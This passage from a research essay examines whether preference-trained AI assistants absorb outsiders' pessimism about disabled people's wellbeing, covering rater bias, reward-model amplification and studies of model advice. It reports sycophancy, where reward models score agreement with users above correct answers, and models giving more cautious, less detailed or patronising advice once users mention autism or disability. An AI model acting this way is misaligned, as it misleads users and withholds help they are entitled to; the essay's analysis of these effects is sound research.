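| Bias towards A | Outsiders choose A | The whole pool chooses A | Learned lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 27% | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 37% | −0.55 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 48% | −0.09 |
| 1.5 | 62% | 59% | 0.35 |
| 2.0 | 73% | 68% | 0.78 |

A bias below 1.0 shrinks B's lead but never makes the reward model score A higher, whatever the share of outsiders. No one has measured the bias for real raters judging advice to disabled users, so it is unclear which row is closest to the truth.

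#### Why more ratings do not help

After 100 comparisons by raters from this pool, the 95% margin of error on the 59% is about ten percentage points either way, so a developer could not yet rule out that the raters were evenly split. After 10,000 comparisons, the margin is one point and the reward model can learn the raters' preference for A with almost no uncertainty, but the extra data does not reduce the bias.

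A shift in the same direction across many raters does not cancel out in a large sample, as individual errors do. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make this point about a different bias in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). They suspect that raters who spend long periods on distressing material come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort, though they have not shown that real raters shift in this way. Assuming a modest correlation within each group, they calculate that 1,000 raters working in groups of 200 under the same conditions could provide as little information as 48 independent raters.

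Quality checks could make the error worse. Developers often treat agreement among raters as a sign of good data, and some may drop raters who give too many unexpected answers. In the example, the raters who live with paralysis disagree with the rest most often. Dropping them would raise A's lead from 0.35 to 0.5.

Whether agreement among raters is a good sign depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters might apply the developers' own views to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide because they represent the public. Choosing the better reply for the woman with the job offer looks most like providing evidence, since there is a fact about which reply would help her. On Coyne's account, raters in that role need relevant knowledge, and adding more raters who lack it doesn't make up for its absence.

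Many developers also give several raters the same pair of replies and record only the majority's choice, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). If five raters from the 90% pool judge each pair, the majority chooses A 66% of the time instead of 59%, which raises the learned lead from 0.35 to 0.66.

A fixed bias of 1.5 probably oversimplifies how raters behave. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often have no settled preference and construct one while rating, from whatever cues are available. In two collections of ratings, they found that inconsistency pushed the results in particular directions. Excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A rater who has never thought about working with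 a spinal injury has to construct an answer, and may well base it on the common picture of paralysis.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which raters' beliefs about an AI agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. Beliefs about a user's abilities could plausibly have the same effect, but the study did not test that.

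#### How training enlarges a small lead

When developers train the language model on these scores, a penalty keeps it from straying too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the effect of such training when the reward is biased in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. If training reaches its ideal result, it multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(*t* × 0.35), where 0.35 is A's lead and *t* measures how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model.

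Suppose the original model writes A and B equally often. With *t* at 1, the trained model writes A 59% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. With *t* at 5 it writes A 85% of the time, and with *t* at 10, 97%. Training can therefore turn a slight majority among the raters into an answer the model gives almost every time.

Shapira and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They gave publicly available reward models questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer. For 30% to 40% of the questions, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than correct ones. When the researchers generated more replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

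Sycophancy could partly cancel the outsiders' bias in the woman's case. She has said she is inclined to accept the job, so raters who like agreement would favour B. If she had said she was inclined to refuse, both tendencies would favour A.

### Small gains and large losses

A rater who slightly prefers A and a rater who thinks B would be a disaster both record the same choice. Suppose 100 users each pick the reply that is better for them. Ninety pick A, which is better for each of them by 0.2 points of wellbeing. The other ten, all wheelchair users, pick B, because the cautious advice in A would make each of them lose a job and 4 points of wellbeing. Giving everyone A gains 18 points for the ninety and loses 40 for the ten. If the ten would each lose only 0.2 points, A would gain 18 and lose 2. The choices are 90 to 10 in both cases, so no method that uses only the choices can distinguish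 them.

Halpern and colleagues review proofs that this is a general problem. Two groups can make identical choices even though a different reply gives each group more welfare on average. This remains true when people choose with some randomness, as the logistic formula assumes. If each rater makes only one comparison, it is also impossible to tell from the data whether a population is indifferent or split evenly between strong opposing preferences.

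*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' ratings. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave it out, which is slightly more convenient for most students but very harmful to the poorer ones. The reward model could not have learned to treat the two groups differently, because its training data did not identify who rated each reply.

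Reward learning also tends to favour replies that few people object to. In the idealised case, it ranks each reply by how often it beats the alternatives on average, a voting rule called the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues note the standard criticism that this rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. Telling a newly disabled woman to take her time is an example of a bland reply that few people would object to.

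Richer questions recover some of the lost information. In some simplified models, two comparisons from each rater are enough to work out how strongly different kinds of people feel, and the time a rater takes to choose is also informative. But these methods measure how strongly the raters feel, so an outsider who is convinced that the woman should wait would count for more without making her any better off.

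### Written rules applied by a model

Replacing raters with written rules may not remove the error, though Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for methods of this kind. If a principle in constitutional AI calls for the reply that better serves the user's long-term wellbeing, the model still has to estimate a paralyzed user's wellbeing from what it learned about paralysis.

Principles also conflict. One may call for respecting users' choices and another for taking care with vulnerable people. If the model counts everyone with a recent spinal injury as vulnerable, the second principle will favour reply A whatever her particular circumstances. As Halpern and colleagues point out, someone must still use discretion when principles conflict, and the principles themselves come from combining people's views.

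A pool of human raters might include a few people who live with paralysis. If a single model judges a million pairs instead, and it has the outsiders' bias, there is no other rater to disagree. Developers could write a principle against assuming that disabled people are unhappy, which a model can apply more consistently than a tired rater would. But the principle would help only where the assumption is explicit enough for the model to recognise.

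In a related method, a language model reads a description of a person and predicts which reply that person would choose. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to combine these predictions with a limited number of real answers, since the predictions are less accurate for some people than for others. Its approach uses several other models to estimate which predictions are likely to be wrong, and collects real answers for those comparisons. In experiments with invented characters, using real answers for 20% of the comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training entirely on predictions and training entirely on true preferences.

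The method can miss a mistake that all the models share. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a wheelchair user would choose reply A, when the true probability is 10%. On the measure Ding and colleagues use, where 0 is perfect and a 50% prediction scores 0.25, the expected error is 0.73. But if the other models are also 90% sure, the estimated error is only 0.09. The system would treat her choice as already well predicted and ask someone else.

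### A diagnosis mentioned in conversation

Even an assistant whose raters had no bias about disability could underestimate a disabled user's wellbeing when it is in use. Suppose a woman mentions her spinal injury, and the assistant has to guess how it affects her life. It expects people with spinal injuries to have a life satisfaction of 3, but everything she has said about her own life points to 7. If it gives the two equal weight, it will forecast 5. An assistant does not literally calculate this average, but its reply will depend on both what she says and what it expected.

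The general expectation counts for more when she says less. If she asked only for help with a cover letter and mentioned her wheelchair in passing, the assistant would have no evidence to weigh against the 3, and it might suggest that she look for part-time work.

It is reasonable to use what is true of a group when little is known about a person. Someone who has good data on spinal injuries and no other information should rely on that data. The error here comes from the expectation of 3. If the expectation were based on self-reports from people some years after their injuries and were 6, the same equal weighting would give 6.5.

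The effect of a disclosure may not look negative. When Wu and Ebling told two older OpenAI models that the subject of a biography was disabled, the models' rewrites stayed highly positive but included words such as "despite" and "resilience". Writing that someone succeeded *despite* blindness assumes that blind people usually don't. A model that made the same assumption when advising the woman could warmly praise her courage in even considering the job, then suggest that she wait.

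### Why behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

An assistant might try to avoid relying on general expectations by learning what a user wants from what she does. Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair turns down a job. She may want to stay near her family, or she may wrongly believe that nobody in a wheelchair could do the work. The assistant can't tell which from her refusal alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general. They model a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions. The planner includes all her errors, such as false beliefs and poor planning. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

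For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore what the person wants and always produce the same behaviour. So her behaviour is compatible with wanting the job, not wanting it, or wanting nothing at all. Watching her for longer would not help, because the proof holds even if the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

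Some of these explanations are silly, but an observer can't rule them out by preferring the simplest, because the silly ones are among the simplest. One is that she wants nothing and acts mechanically. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake, so a refusal based on a false belief perfectly expresses her values. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation will be more complicated, because it has to specify which mistakes she makes and how large they are. They also prove that the reversed explanation, in which she reliably picks what she likes less, is about as simple as the original.

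They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as reasonable, which do not come from observing behaviour. People judge one another's motives fairly successfully, presumably because they share many of these assumptions. With disability, a shared assumption may cause the error. Someone who assumes that a sensible person would be miserable in a wheelchair will interpret the woman's enthusiasm as denial and her refusal as good judgement.

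The raters' choices are ambiguous in the same way. If outsiders choose A 62% of the time, they may favour B by 1.0 on its merits but hold a false belief worth 1.5 in favour of A, or they may hold no false belief and favour A by 0.5 because it is more cautious. A developer who wanted to subtract the bias would need evidence of its size beyond the choices themselves.

In a more recent proof, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026, *From Observation to Intervention*) show that someone who learns from experience but perceives it with a fixed bias can behave exactly like an unbiased person in different circumstances. Suppose the woman tries the job for a while and 70% of her days there are good, but she expects so little that she registers only 60% of those good days as good. She will act like an unbiased person in a job where 42% of days are good. An assistant that saw only how often she chose to go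 in could not tell whether the job was bad or she was undercounting the good days.

Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can detect some biases by intervening. If someone discounts evidence against her beliefs, making her fail repeatedly will expose the bias, because she will carry on when an unbiased person would give up. This method can fail for a fixed bias like the one in the example, and nobody should cause a user bad days at work to find out what she thinks. An assistant can instead ask her how the days went, which the proof does not cover because its observer sees only actions.

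Inferring wants from behaviour can still work. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system for Google Maps that inferred from 110 million trips how drivers weigh distance, traffic, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Drivers make similar trips repeatedly and find out how long each one took, so a false belief about a road probably won't last. People rarely move to a new city after a spinal injury more than once, so they have less chance to correct a false belief about such a move before making it.

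*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests getting round the problem by collecting behaviour in cases where the rewards are already known and learning how the two are related. For disability, this would mean matching records of what people chose or expected soon after an injury with how they said their lives were going years later. The self-reports would supply the information that behaviour leaves out, so any scale recalibration or missing answers would affect the method too.

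### Why the error might not pass through

Disabled people have written memoirs, blogs, articles and many forum posts. A language model predicts what would come next in a particular kind of text, rather than averaging everything it was trained on. A message from a woman who uses a wheelchair resembles other writing by wheelchair users, so the model may draw on their experience more than their share of the training text would suggest. But the assistant's task is to write the adviser's reply, and outsiders probably wrote most of the advice it learned from.

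Published research on the disability paradox could also correct the error. But a question about a job offer looks little like a question about psychology, so a model may not apply the research unless something in the conversation prompts it to.

Training against negative stereotypes could also reduce the error. If developers tell raters to mark down patronising replies, or if raters dislike them anyway, outsiders' bias towards A might fall from 1.5 to 0.5. The reward model would then favour B by 0.55 even if 90% of raters were outsiders. Christian and colleagues found that enough comparisons can weaken what a reward model learned from its pretraining text, so this training could also correct some of what the assistant learned from pretraining.

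Training on raters' feedback would work best on errors that raters can see. A rater can easily spot a sentence calling life in a wheelchair tragic. It is harder to notice that a kind suggestion to wait rests on a low forecast of the user's wellbeing, particularly for a rater who makes the same forecast. The assistant might learn to stop calling such lives tragic but still make suggestions based on the low forecast. Training could also overcorrect and make the assistant's forecasts for chronic pain and depression too optimistic.

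## What tests of language models have found

Training could lead a model to underestimate or overestimate disabled people's wellbeing, and experiments have found signs of both. Some models exaggerated how much poor health lowers life satisfaction, and some gave more cautious advice to users who mentioned autism. But when researchers asked models to write as disabled people, the writing was almost uniformly upbeat. None of these experiments compared a model's predictions with disabled people's own ratings for each condition, so they are only indirect evidence about whether models inherit outsiders' mistaken predictions.

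### Predicting life satisfaction from a survey profile

The closest test used the World Values Survey, which asks people about their circumstances, opinions and satisfaction with life. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 respondents from each of 64 countries and turned each person's answers into a short profile with their age, income, job, health, sense of freedom and several dozen other details. Four models then used the profiles to predict how satisfied each person was with life.

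The predictions were off by an average of between 1.57 points (GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3) and 1.80 points (Gemma 3). Linear regression, a standard statistical method, was off by 1.37, though it had the advantage of being fitted to 80% of the same data before the researchers tested it on the rest. But Gemma's average error was 0.43 points larger than the regression's, and the researchers note that becoming unemployed or getting married changes life satisfaction by about 0.4 points.

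These averages count predictions that are too high and too low equally, so pessimism has to be judged from the mean predictions. Respondents rated their lives at 7.01 on average, while Llama's predictions averaged 6.95, GPT-4o mini's 6.93, Claude 3.5 Haiku's 7.34 and Gemma's 6.00. Only Gemma was clearly pessimistic about people in general. Part of its shortfall may come from a difference in scales, since the survey used 1 to 10 and the prompt asked for an answer from 0 to 10. Converting Gemma's average to the survey's scale raises it to 6.4.

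Respondents had also rated their own health, from very good to very poor. The researchers estimated how much each characteristic raised or lowered life satisfaction with the others held constant, first in people's real answers and then in each model's predictions. People in poor health were much less satisfied, and the models consistently predicted an even larger loss. The models' scale spanned ten points and the survey's spanned nine, which would make the predicted loss look about 11% too large.

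The models gave too little weight to income and to people's sense of freedom, and three of the four gave too much to education. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that models overrate influences that are prominent in what people write and underrate subtler ones. Poor health fits that explanation, and disability probably would too. The resulting errors would resemble the focusing illusion but have a different cause.

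A model can exaggerate a loss of wellbeing without making its forecast too low. Suppose a model's forecasts are 0.3 points too high for healthy people, and it deducts 1.3 points for poor health when the real loss is 1.0. The two errors cancel, so its forecasts for people in poor health are right on average. If its forecasts for healthy people were 1 point too low instead, the same deduction would make its forecasts for people in poor health 1.3 points too low.

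Every method, including regression, made its largest errors for people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below. The models' predictions were clustered much more tightly around the average than people's real answers, so they will usually have been too high for the least satisfied. A model could therefore exaggerate the average harm of poor health and still underestimate how unhappy the least satisfied ill people are.

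Self-rated health is also a poor measure of disability. A wheelchair user who feels well may call her health good, as most of the stroke survivors described earlier did, and her profile would then not suggest a disability. Someone with depression may call his health poor partly because of low mood. The exaggerated loss is evidence about people who feel ill, and many disabled people do not feel ill.

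#### Correcting a model by adding a fact

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also tried to correct a regional error. Claude 3.5 Haiku had predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were about as satisfied with their lives as similar people in the United States, or more so, when they were much less satisfied. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that sub-Saharan African countries tend to report lower average life satisfaction than many other regions. The model's errors for the four countries fell substantially, though some of the gap remained.

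Predictions also changed for Latin American countries and for others the sentence did not mention, such as Japan and Germany. Early signs suggested that the model was weighing income and health differently too. Similarly, a sentence saying that disabled people report better lives than outsiders expect might improve forecasts for paralysis but raise forecasts for chronic pain that were already too high.

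Another of their experiments suggests how a correction could spread. The researchers gave models fabricated research papers linking life satisfaction to absurd habits. In one version, hearing unicorn voices every day made people more satisfied and having a dinosaur companion made them less satisfied. The models then predicted the life satisfaction of people with habits the papers had not mentioned, such as keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. Three of the four models shifted their predictions gradually, depending on how close the new habit's wording was to each habit in the papers, while Claude's predictions hardly changed.

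A model that generalises from wording in this way could apply what it has read about the first weeks of paralysis to someone who was injured ten years ago, because descriptions of the two situations share most of their words.

### Choosing between life stories

*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can tell which lives people want. The researchers used 28 short stories, each covering a person's work, family, interests and death, and randomly varied details such as income and age at death. A broadly representative sample of Americans read the stories in pairs and answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" The analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs, answering immediately in one version and after reasoning in another.

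Two people who read the same pair made the same choice 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person more often, about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% after reasoning. One reason is that people are less consistent. When they saw a pair again four weeks later, they repeated their choice 74% of the time, whereas GPT-5.4 repeated its choice more than 90% of the time. After allowing for people's inconsistency, the researchers estimate that the model identified the majority's real preference in 86% to 92% of pairs.

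In a quarter of the pairs, one story included a sentence saying that the person had been in good health before any final illness. That sentence affected GPT-5.4's choices 4.7 times as much as people's when the model answered immediately, and 3.6 times as much after reasoning. If the model gives health that much more weight than people do, it might well overrate the harm of disability.

But the human figure is too uncertain for a useful comparison. With the human estimate set at 1, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.7 to 3.7, so people may have cared nearly as much as the model did, or not at all. Dividing each weight by the weight on income, which corrects for careless answers, changes the ratios to 3.7 and 4.0 but leaves them just as uncertain. On longevity and hardship at work, where the human figures are more precise, the model's immediate answers implied values within 50%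 of people's.

Even if the model had precisely matched people's choices about health, that would not have shown it was right about wellbeing, because most of the people choosing had no experience of any given condition. They were also choosing the life they wanted rather than predicting how it would feel.

Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that models may be reproducing "systematic biases that masquerade as preferences". They had reason to hope otherwise, since human writing records which lives seem "enviable or pitiable". But outsiders' pity is the suspected source of their errors about disability, so a model that learned this pity accurately would predict disabled people's wellbeing badly. Abdel Haq and colleagues propose testing models in cases where the errors in people's judgements are already known. Disability would be a good case, at least for conditions where researchers have measured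 the error, such as kidney failure.

GPT-5.4 also received each respondent's age, gender and family situation, and in another version the person's attitudes to money, work, hardship and risk as well. Neither version noticeably improved the results. If this holds for advice, telling an assistant more about the woman with the job offer may not stop it from recommending what most people would prefer.

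### Advice after a user mentions autism

In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested how language models' advice changes when users say they are autistic. For each of 12 common stereotypes of autistic people, such as being introverted, obsessive or uninterested in romance, they had language models write 120 everyday dilemmas in the form "Should I do A or B?" In one, the user feels drained after work and wonders whether to join colleagues for drinks. Six models answered every dilemma under four conditions: the user said nothing personal, said they were autistic, said they had the stereotypical trait, or said they had its opposite. This produced 345,000 answers.

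Mentioning autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. Advice about invitations changed most. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining 74.4% of the time when the user mentioned autism and 15.5% otherwise. All six models became more likely to advise declining, by a factor of about 2.4 on average. Most also became more likely to advise against trying something new, going on a date or confronting someone. Advice on dilemmas about honesty barely changed.

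The models may have assumed that autistic users had the stereotypical traits, but this seems to explain only part of the change in their advice. If it were the full explanation, mentioning autism should have changed the advice most in the same dilemmas where claiming a trait did. This was partly true of the dilemmas about invitations and new experiences, but across all the stereotypes the average correlation was only 0.01 to 0.33, depending on the model. Wohn and colleagues suspect that a more general caution also affected the advice, as did a tendency to give the answer an autistic person would stereotypically want.

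More cautious advice is not necessarily worse. Some autistic people find a noisy bar exhausting, and the study did not record how anyone felt after going or staying at home, so it shows that the advice changed but not which advice was mistaken. Still, a jump from 15.5% to 74.4% is very large for a single fact about the user, given how much autistic people differ in how they feel about company.

The researchers interviewed 11 autistic adults about examples of the advice, and opinion was divided. They don't report how many took each side, but two of the people they quote valued the caution, two objected to it, and others' views depended on the dilemma. One who valued it did not want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". One who objected said, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Another was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone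 out, though someone else thought the advice made some sense. Most said they would still mention their autism when asking for this kind of advice.

Some interviewees became less critical after reading the model's explanations. One had expected the reasoning to be condescending and was surprised that it was about the user's comfort. But a considerate explanation can still rest on a pessimistic prediction of how the evening would go, so the interviewee's original suspicion may have been partly right.

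If models respond to paralysis as they did to autism, the woman with the job offer might get different advice depending on whether she mentions her wheelchair. However, the dilemmas were artificial, and the models had to pick one of two options, whereas an assistant in an ordinary conversation could ask her a question first.

### Cheerful posts by imaginary disabled people

In *Do LLMs Authentically Represent Affective Experiences of People with Disabilities*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2025) found what looks like the opposite error. They had three models write social media posts as a person with autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, depression or an unspecified disability. Each model wrote 360 posts, in which the imaginary person introduced themselves and then described their day, their feelings or their experience of disability. For comparison, they collected 1,250 posts by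 disabled people from six Reddit forums.

A program that scores the emotional tone of words rated 53% of the real posts as negative and between 96.4% and 99.7% of each model's posts as positive. Another program found signs of moderate or severe depression in 47% of the real posts and in at most about 4% of any model's. GPT-4o mini's posts showed no such signs even when it wrote as someone with depression.

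The real posts are not a fair sample of disabled people's lives. People often post on a disability forum because something has gone wrong, such as a refused benefit claim or a painful new symptom. A deaf person having a good week may post on a gardening forum instead and not mention being deaf. The researchers also kept only posts where writers discussed their own disability or illness, which would exclude much of ordinary life.

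One of the six forums was about depression and supplied 204 of the posts. Even if all of those were negative, about 44% of the remaining posts were too, so that forum cannot explain the whole difference. The type of post also contributes to the difference, because the models were introducing themselves to strangers, when most people are cheerful, while many of the real writers wanted help. The tone of a post is also a weak guide to life satisfaction, because someone content with her life can write an angry post about a broken lift.

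The models' posts are still implausible, because hardly any group of people, disabled or not, would write cheerfully 96% of the time, and people with depression are especially unlikely to. But the 53% figure cannot be used to measure how much the models overestimated disabled people's wellbeing.

#### How cheerful posts and low forecasts can coexist

*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026), a longer study by the same researchers, helps to reconcile these results. It had the same models write posts as "a person", with no mention of disability. Those posts were nearly all positive too, so the cheerfulness was mostly the models' usual style. But the posts written as imaginary disabled people contained fewer words associated with joy, and more associated with sadness, than those written as "a person". A model's posts can therefore be too cheerful about everyone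 and still portray disabled people's lives as sadder than other people's.

Words about careers, travel, festivals and dinner were also more typical of the posts that didn't mention disability, while the disabled characters wrote more about inclusion, struggle, strength and victory. Praise for a victory over disability suggests low expectations, as the word "despite" did in the biographies that Wu and Ebling studied. An assistant with the same associations might not discuss the woman's job offer as an ordinary career move.

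*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT compared two CVs that were identical except that one mentioned disability. The paper reports that ChatGPT often added effusive praise for the candidate whose CV mentioned disability while subtly playing down that candidate's experience in the same reply.

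The form of the answer may also affect what a test finds. Bombieri and colleagues describe a study in which models filled in questionnaires as disabled people. The imaginary respondents had less education, lower incomes and lower life satisfaction than others. Training can make the tone of a post more polite, which can hide assumptions about disabled people's lives that are easier to see in questionnaire answers. The lower life satisfaction scores, however, would be an error only if they exaggerated the real gap.

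### Other tests of disability bias

Several other experiments compare how models respond with and without a mention of disability. According to Bombieri and colleagues, models tested in AccessEval gave answers with a more negative tone, more stereotypes and more factual errors when questions mentioned disability than when they were neutral. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (November 2026) reports that models give less technical detail once a user discloses a disability. Neither result is about wellbeing, but such answers could harm the woman with the job offer, who needs correct facts about employment law and accessible housing, in as much detail as anyone else would get.

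*Who's Asking?* (2025) examines what models infer about users from questions that mention a disability. Models can guess traits such as education and social class from a message that never states them. This complicates any test of their wellbeing forecasts, because a model that assumes a wheelchair user is poor may predict low life satisfaction because of the assumed poverty rather than the disability.

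In *Common Sense or Ableism?*, Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) examined tests that developers use to measure models' common sense. The accepted answer to one item, on how to show that you are sad, is to frown, which assumes that other people can see your face. For about 15% of 900 such items, at least one annotator with autism, long COVID or a vision impairment judged the accepted answer very unlikely to hold for someone with their condition.

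GPT-5 and two older models were poor at spotting the same items. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 36% to 59%, where guessing would score 50%. But the annotators rarely agreed with one another, so no model could have matched all of them. The study is better evidence that common-sense tests can reward ignoring disability than that models reason badly about disability.

### Old models and new ones

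Most of the evidence comes from models that are now old. The table shows which models each main study used and how closely its task relates to disability.

| Study | Models | What the models learned about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Bombieri and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash | A named disability |
| Wohn and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3 | Autism |
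| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 | Self-rated health |
| Abdel Haq and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Sometimes that the person had been in good health |
| Powdthavee | GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.7 Plus | Nothing about health or disability |

The studies of the newest models are the least relevant to disability. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) repeated the survey experiment in September 2026 with six newer models and 93,901 people. But the profiles left out self-rated health, so the study can't show whether newer models still exaggerate the effect of poor health.

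It does show that newer models' predictions still vary too little from person to person. Among people at the same income level, actual life satisfaction had an average standard deviation of 2.17 points, compared with 0.86 to 1.64 for the models' predictions. Powdthavee found that regression also narrows the spread, and some narrowing is sensible when a forecaster gives a single best guess for each person. But if someone treats those guesses as the group's actual distribution, predictions bunched in the middle would hide a split like the one between happy and unhappy people in the survey of locked-in syndrome.

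Powdthavee also gave each of 2,000 profiles all ten possible income levels in turn. Claude Sonnet 5's prediction rose by 0.154 points for each step up in income. Nothing else in the profiles changed, so the stated income must have caused the rise. A researcher could test the effect of disability in the same way, by adding and removing a spinal injury.

Newer models might predict the wellbeing of disabled people more accurately because they reason more before answering and may be more likely to apply the research on adaptation. They might also be better at wording their answers so that a low forecast doesn't show. Results from GPT-5.4 give little guidance, since its estimated weight on good health, relative to income, was about as high with reasoning as without.

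### The missing direct test

A direct test would ask models to predict the life satisfaction of real disabled people and compare the errors with those of human outsiders. It would need ratings from people with a range of conditions, such as spinal cord injury, deafness from birth, blindness acquired in middle age, chronic pain and depression. The researchers should use unpublished ratings, as Abdel Haq and colleagues did with their survey, so that a model could not have learned the answers in training.

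Each person's profile would give their condition, how long they have had it, and details such as age, income and work. Including income would prevent a model from guessing it from the condition. The models and a group of people without the condition would read the same profiles and answer the same question on the same scale: "Overall, how satisfied is this person with life these days?"

The test should compare signed prediction errors, because absolute errors don't show whether predictions were too pessimistic. It should also include similar people without a disability, since a forecaster may underestimate everyone's wellbeing. The table gives invented results for one condition.

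| | People with a spinal injury | Similar people without a disability | Error specific to disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rating | 6.0 | 7.2 | |
| Human outsiders' prediction | 4.0 | 7.0 | |
| Human outsiders' error | −2.0 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Model's prediction | 4.9 | 6.9 | |
| Model's error | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

The last column subtracts the error for people without a disability from the error for people with one. Here the model's disability-specific error is a little under half the size of the human one. An error near zero would suggest that the model had not picked up the outsiders' mistake or that training had corrected it, and an error more negative than −1.8 would suggest that training had made it worse.

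If disabled people's ratings are inaccurate, the model's measured error changes, but the comparison between the model and the human outsiders does not. For people with a spinal injury, the model's prediction is 0.9 points higher than the outsiders'. If scale recalibration had made the ratings a point too high, the outsiders' error would shrink to −1.0 and the model's to −0.1, but the model would still be less pessimistic by 0.9 points.

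About 400 people with each condition would be enough to detect an average error that could change an assistant's advice. Individual errors in the 64-country study had a standard deviation of roughly 2 points, so the average error across 400 people would have a margin of about 0.2 points either way. Results for each condition should stay separate, because a forecast too low for paralysis and one too high for chronic pain could cancel out.

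Separate results for each condition would also help show where the error came from. If models learned it from outsiders, their errors should be largest for the conditions that outsiders misjudge most. If a model was equally pessimistic about every condition, it would more likely be applying a general assumption that illness is bad. Researchers could then use Powdthavee's method to check whether the condition itself was responsible, by adding it to and removing it from otherwise identical profiles.

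A model might forecast wellbeing accurately when a researcher asks for a number and still give a user advice that assumes much lower wellbeing. Tests should therefore also have the same models answer messages like the one from the woman with the job offer, some mentioning a disability and some not. Half of the users should be inclined to accept and half to refuse, so that a model that merely agrees with users does not appear unbiased.

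Advice is harder to score than a number. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) uses two language models as judges and treats a measure as exploratory when the judges agree too little. For disability, two judges could agree because they share the outsiders' assumption. People who have the disability should therefore score at least some of the replies, without knowing which users had mentioned it.

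## Whether following stated preferences avoids the error

An assistant that did what users asked would not have to forecast their wellbeing, so it could not act on a forecast that was too low. But the users would still be making forecasts. Someone choosing between two ways of living with a disability expects each to be a certain way. If she has lived with the disability only briefly or not at all, her expectations may come from the same outsiders' accounts that the assistant learned from.

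### Preferences that contain a forecast

Suppose the woman with the job offer decides to refuse it because she expects her life satisfaction to be 4 in the new city and 5 at home. Suppose also that people who took similar jobs soon after a spinal injury report an average of 6. If she heard this and thought it applied to her, she would accept the job, even though she would still want the same things from life. Her refusal therefore depends on a prediction that may be wrong.

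She might instead refuse because her mother is ill and she wants to be nearby, and surveys of wheelchair users are irrelevant to that reason. An assistant that only follows stated preferences has no need to ask which reason she has.

Many statements are harder to sort. A man who says he could never bear to have someone else wash him may be predicting that he would feel humiliated every morning. People who have had personal assistants for years could confirm or correct that prediction. Or he may value doing such things for himself, regardless of how he would feel about the help. He may not know which he means until someone asks him.

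Medical knowledge does not prevent this mistake. Gerhart and colleagues surveyed emergency staff, many of whom said they would want only pain relief after a severe spinal injury. If they had put that wish in writing and were later injured, many of them would probably be refusing a life they would be glad to have.

### Long experience, recent onset and no experience

How much a preference relies on guesswork depends on how long the person has lived with the condition. The table shows what each of the three views recommends at different stages.

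| Experience | What the user wants | Stated-preference view | Inferred-interest view | Self-report view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | A woman who has used a wheelchair for 15 years wants to refuse a risky operation that might let her walk | It helps her to refuse | It argues for the operation if it thinks life in a wheelchair goes badly | It trusts her account of her life, tells her what people who had the operation report, and helps with her decision |
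| Recent | The woman with the job offer wants to sell her flat and live with her parents for good, because she expects never to manage alone | It helps her to sell | It supports the sale if it shares her expectation, and otherwise argues against it | It tells her how people live some years after similar injuries, then helps with her decision |
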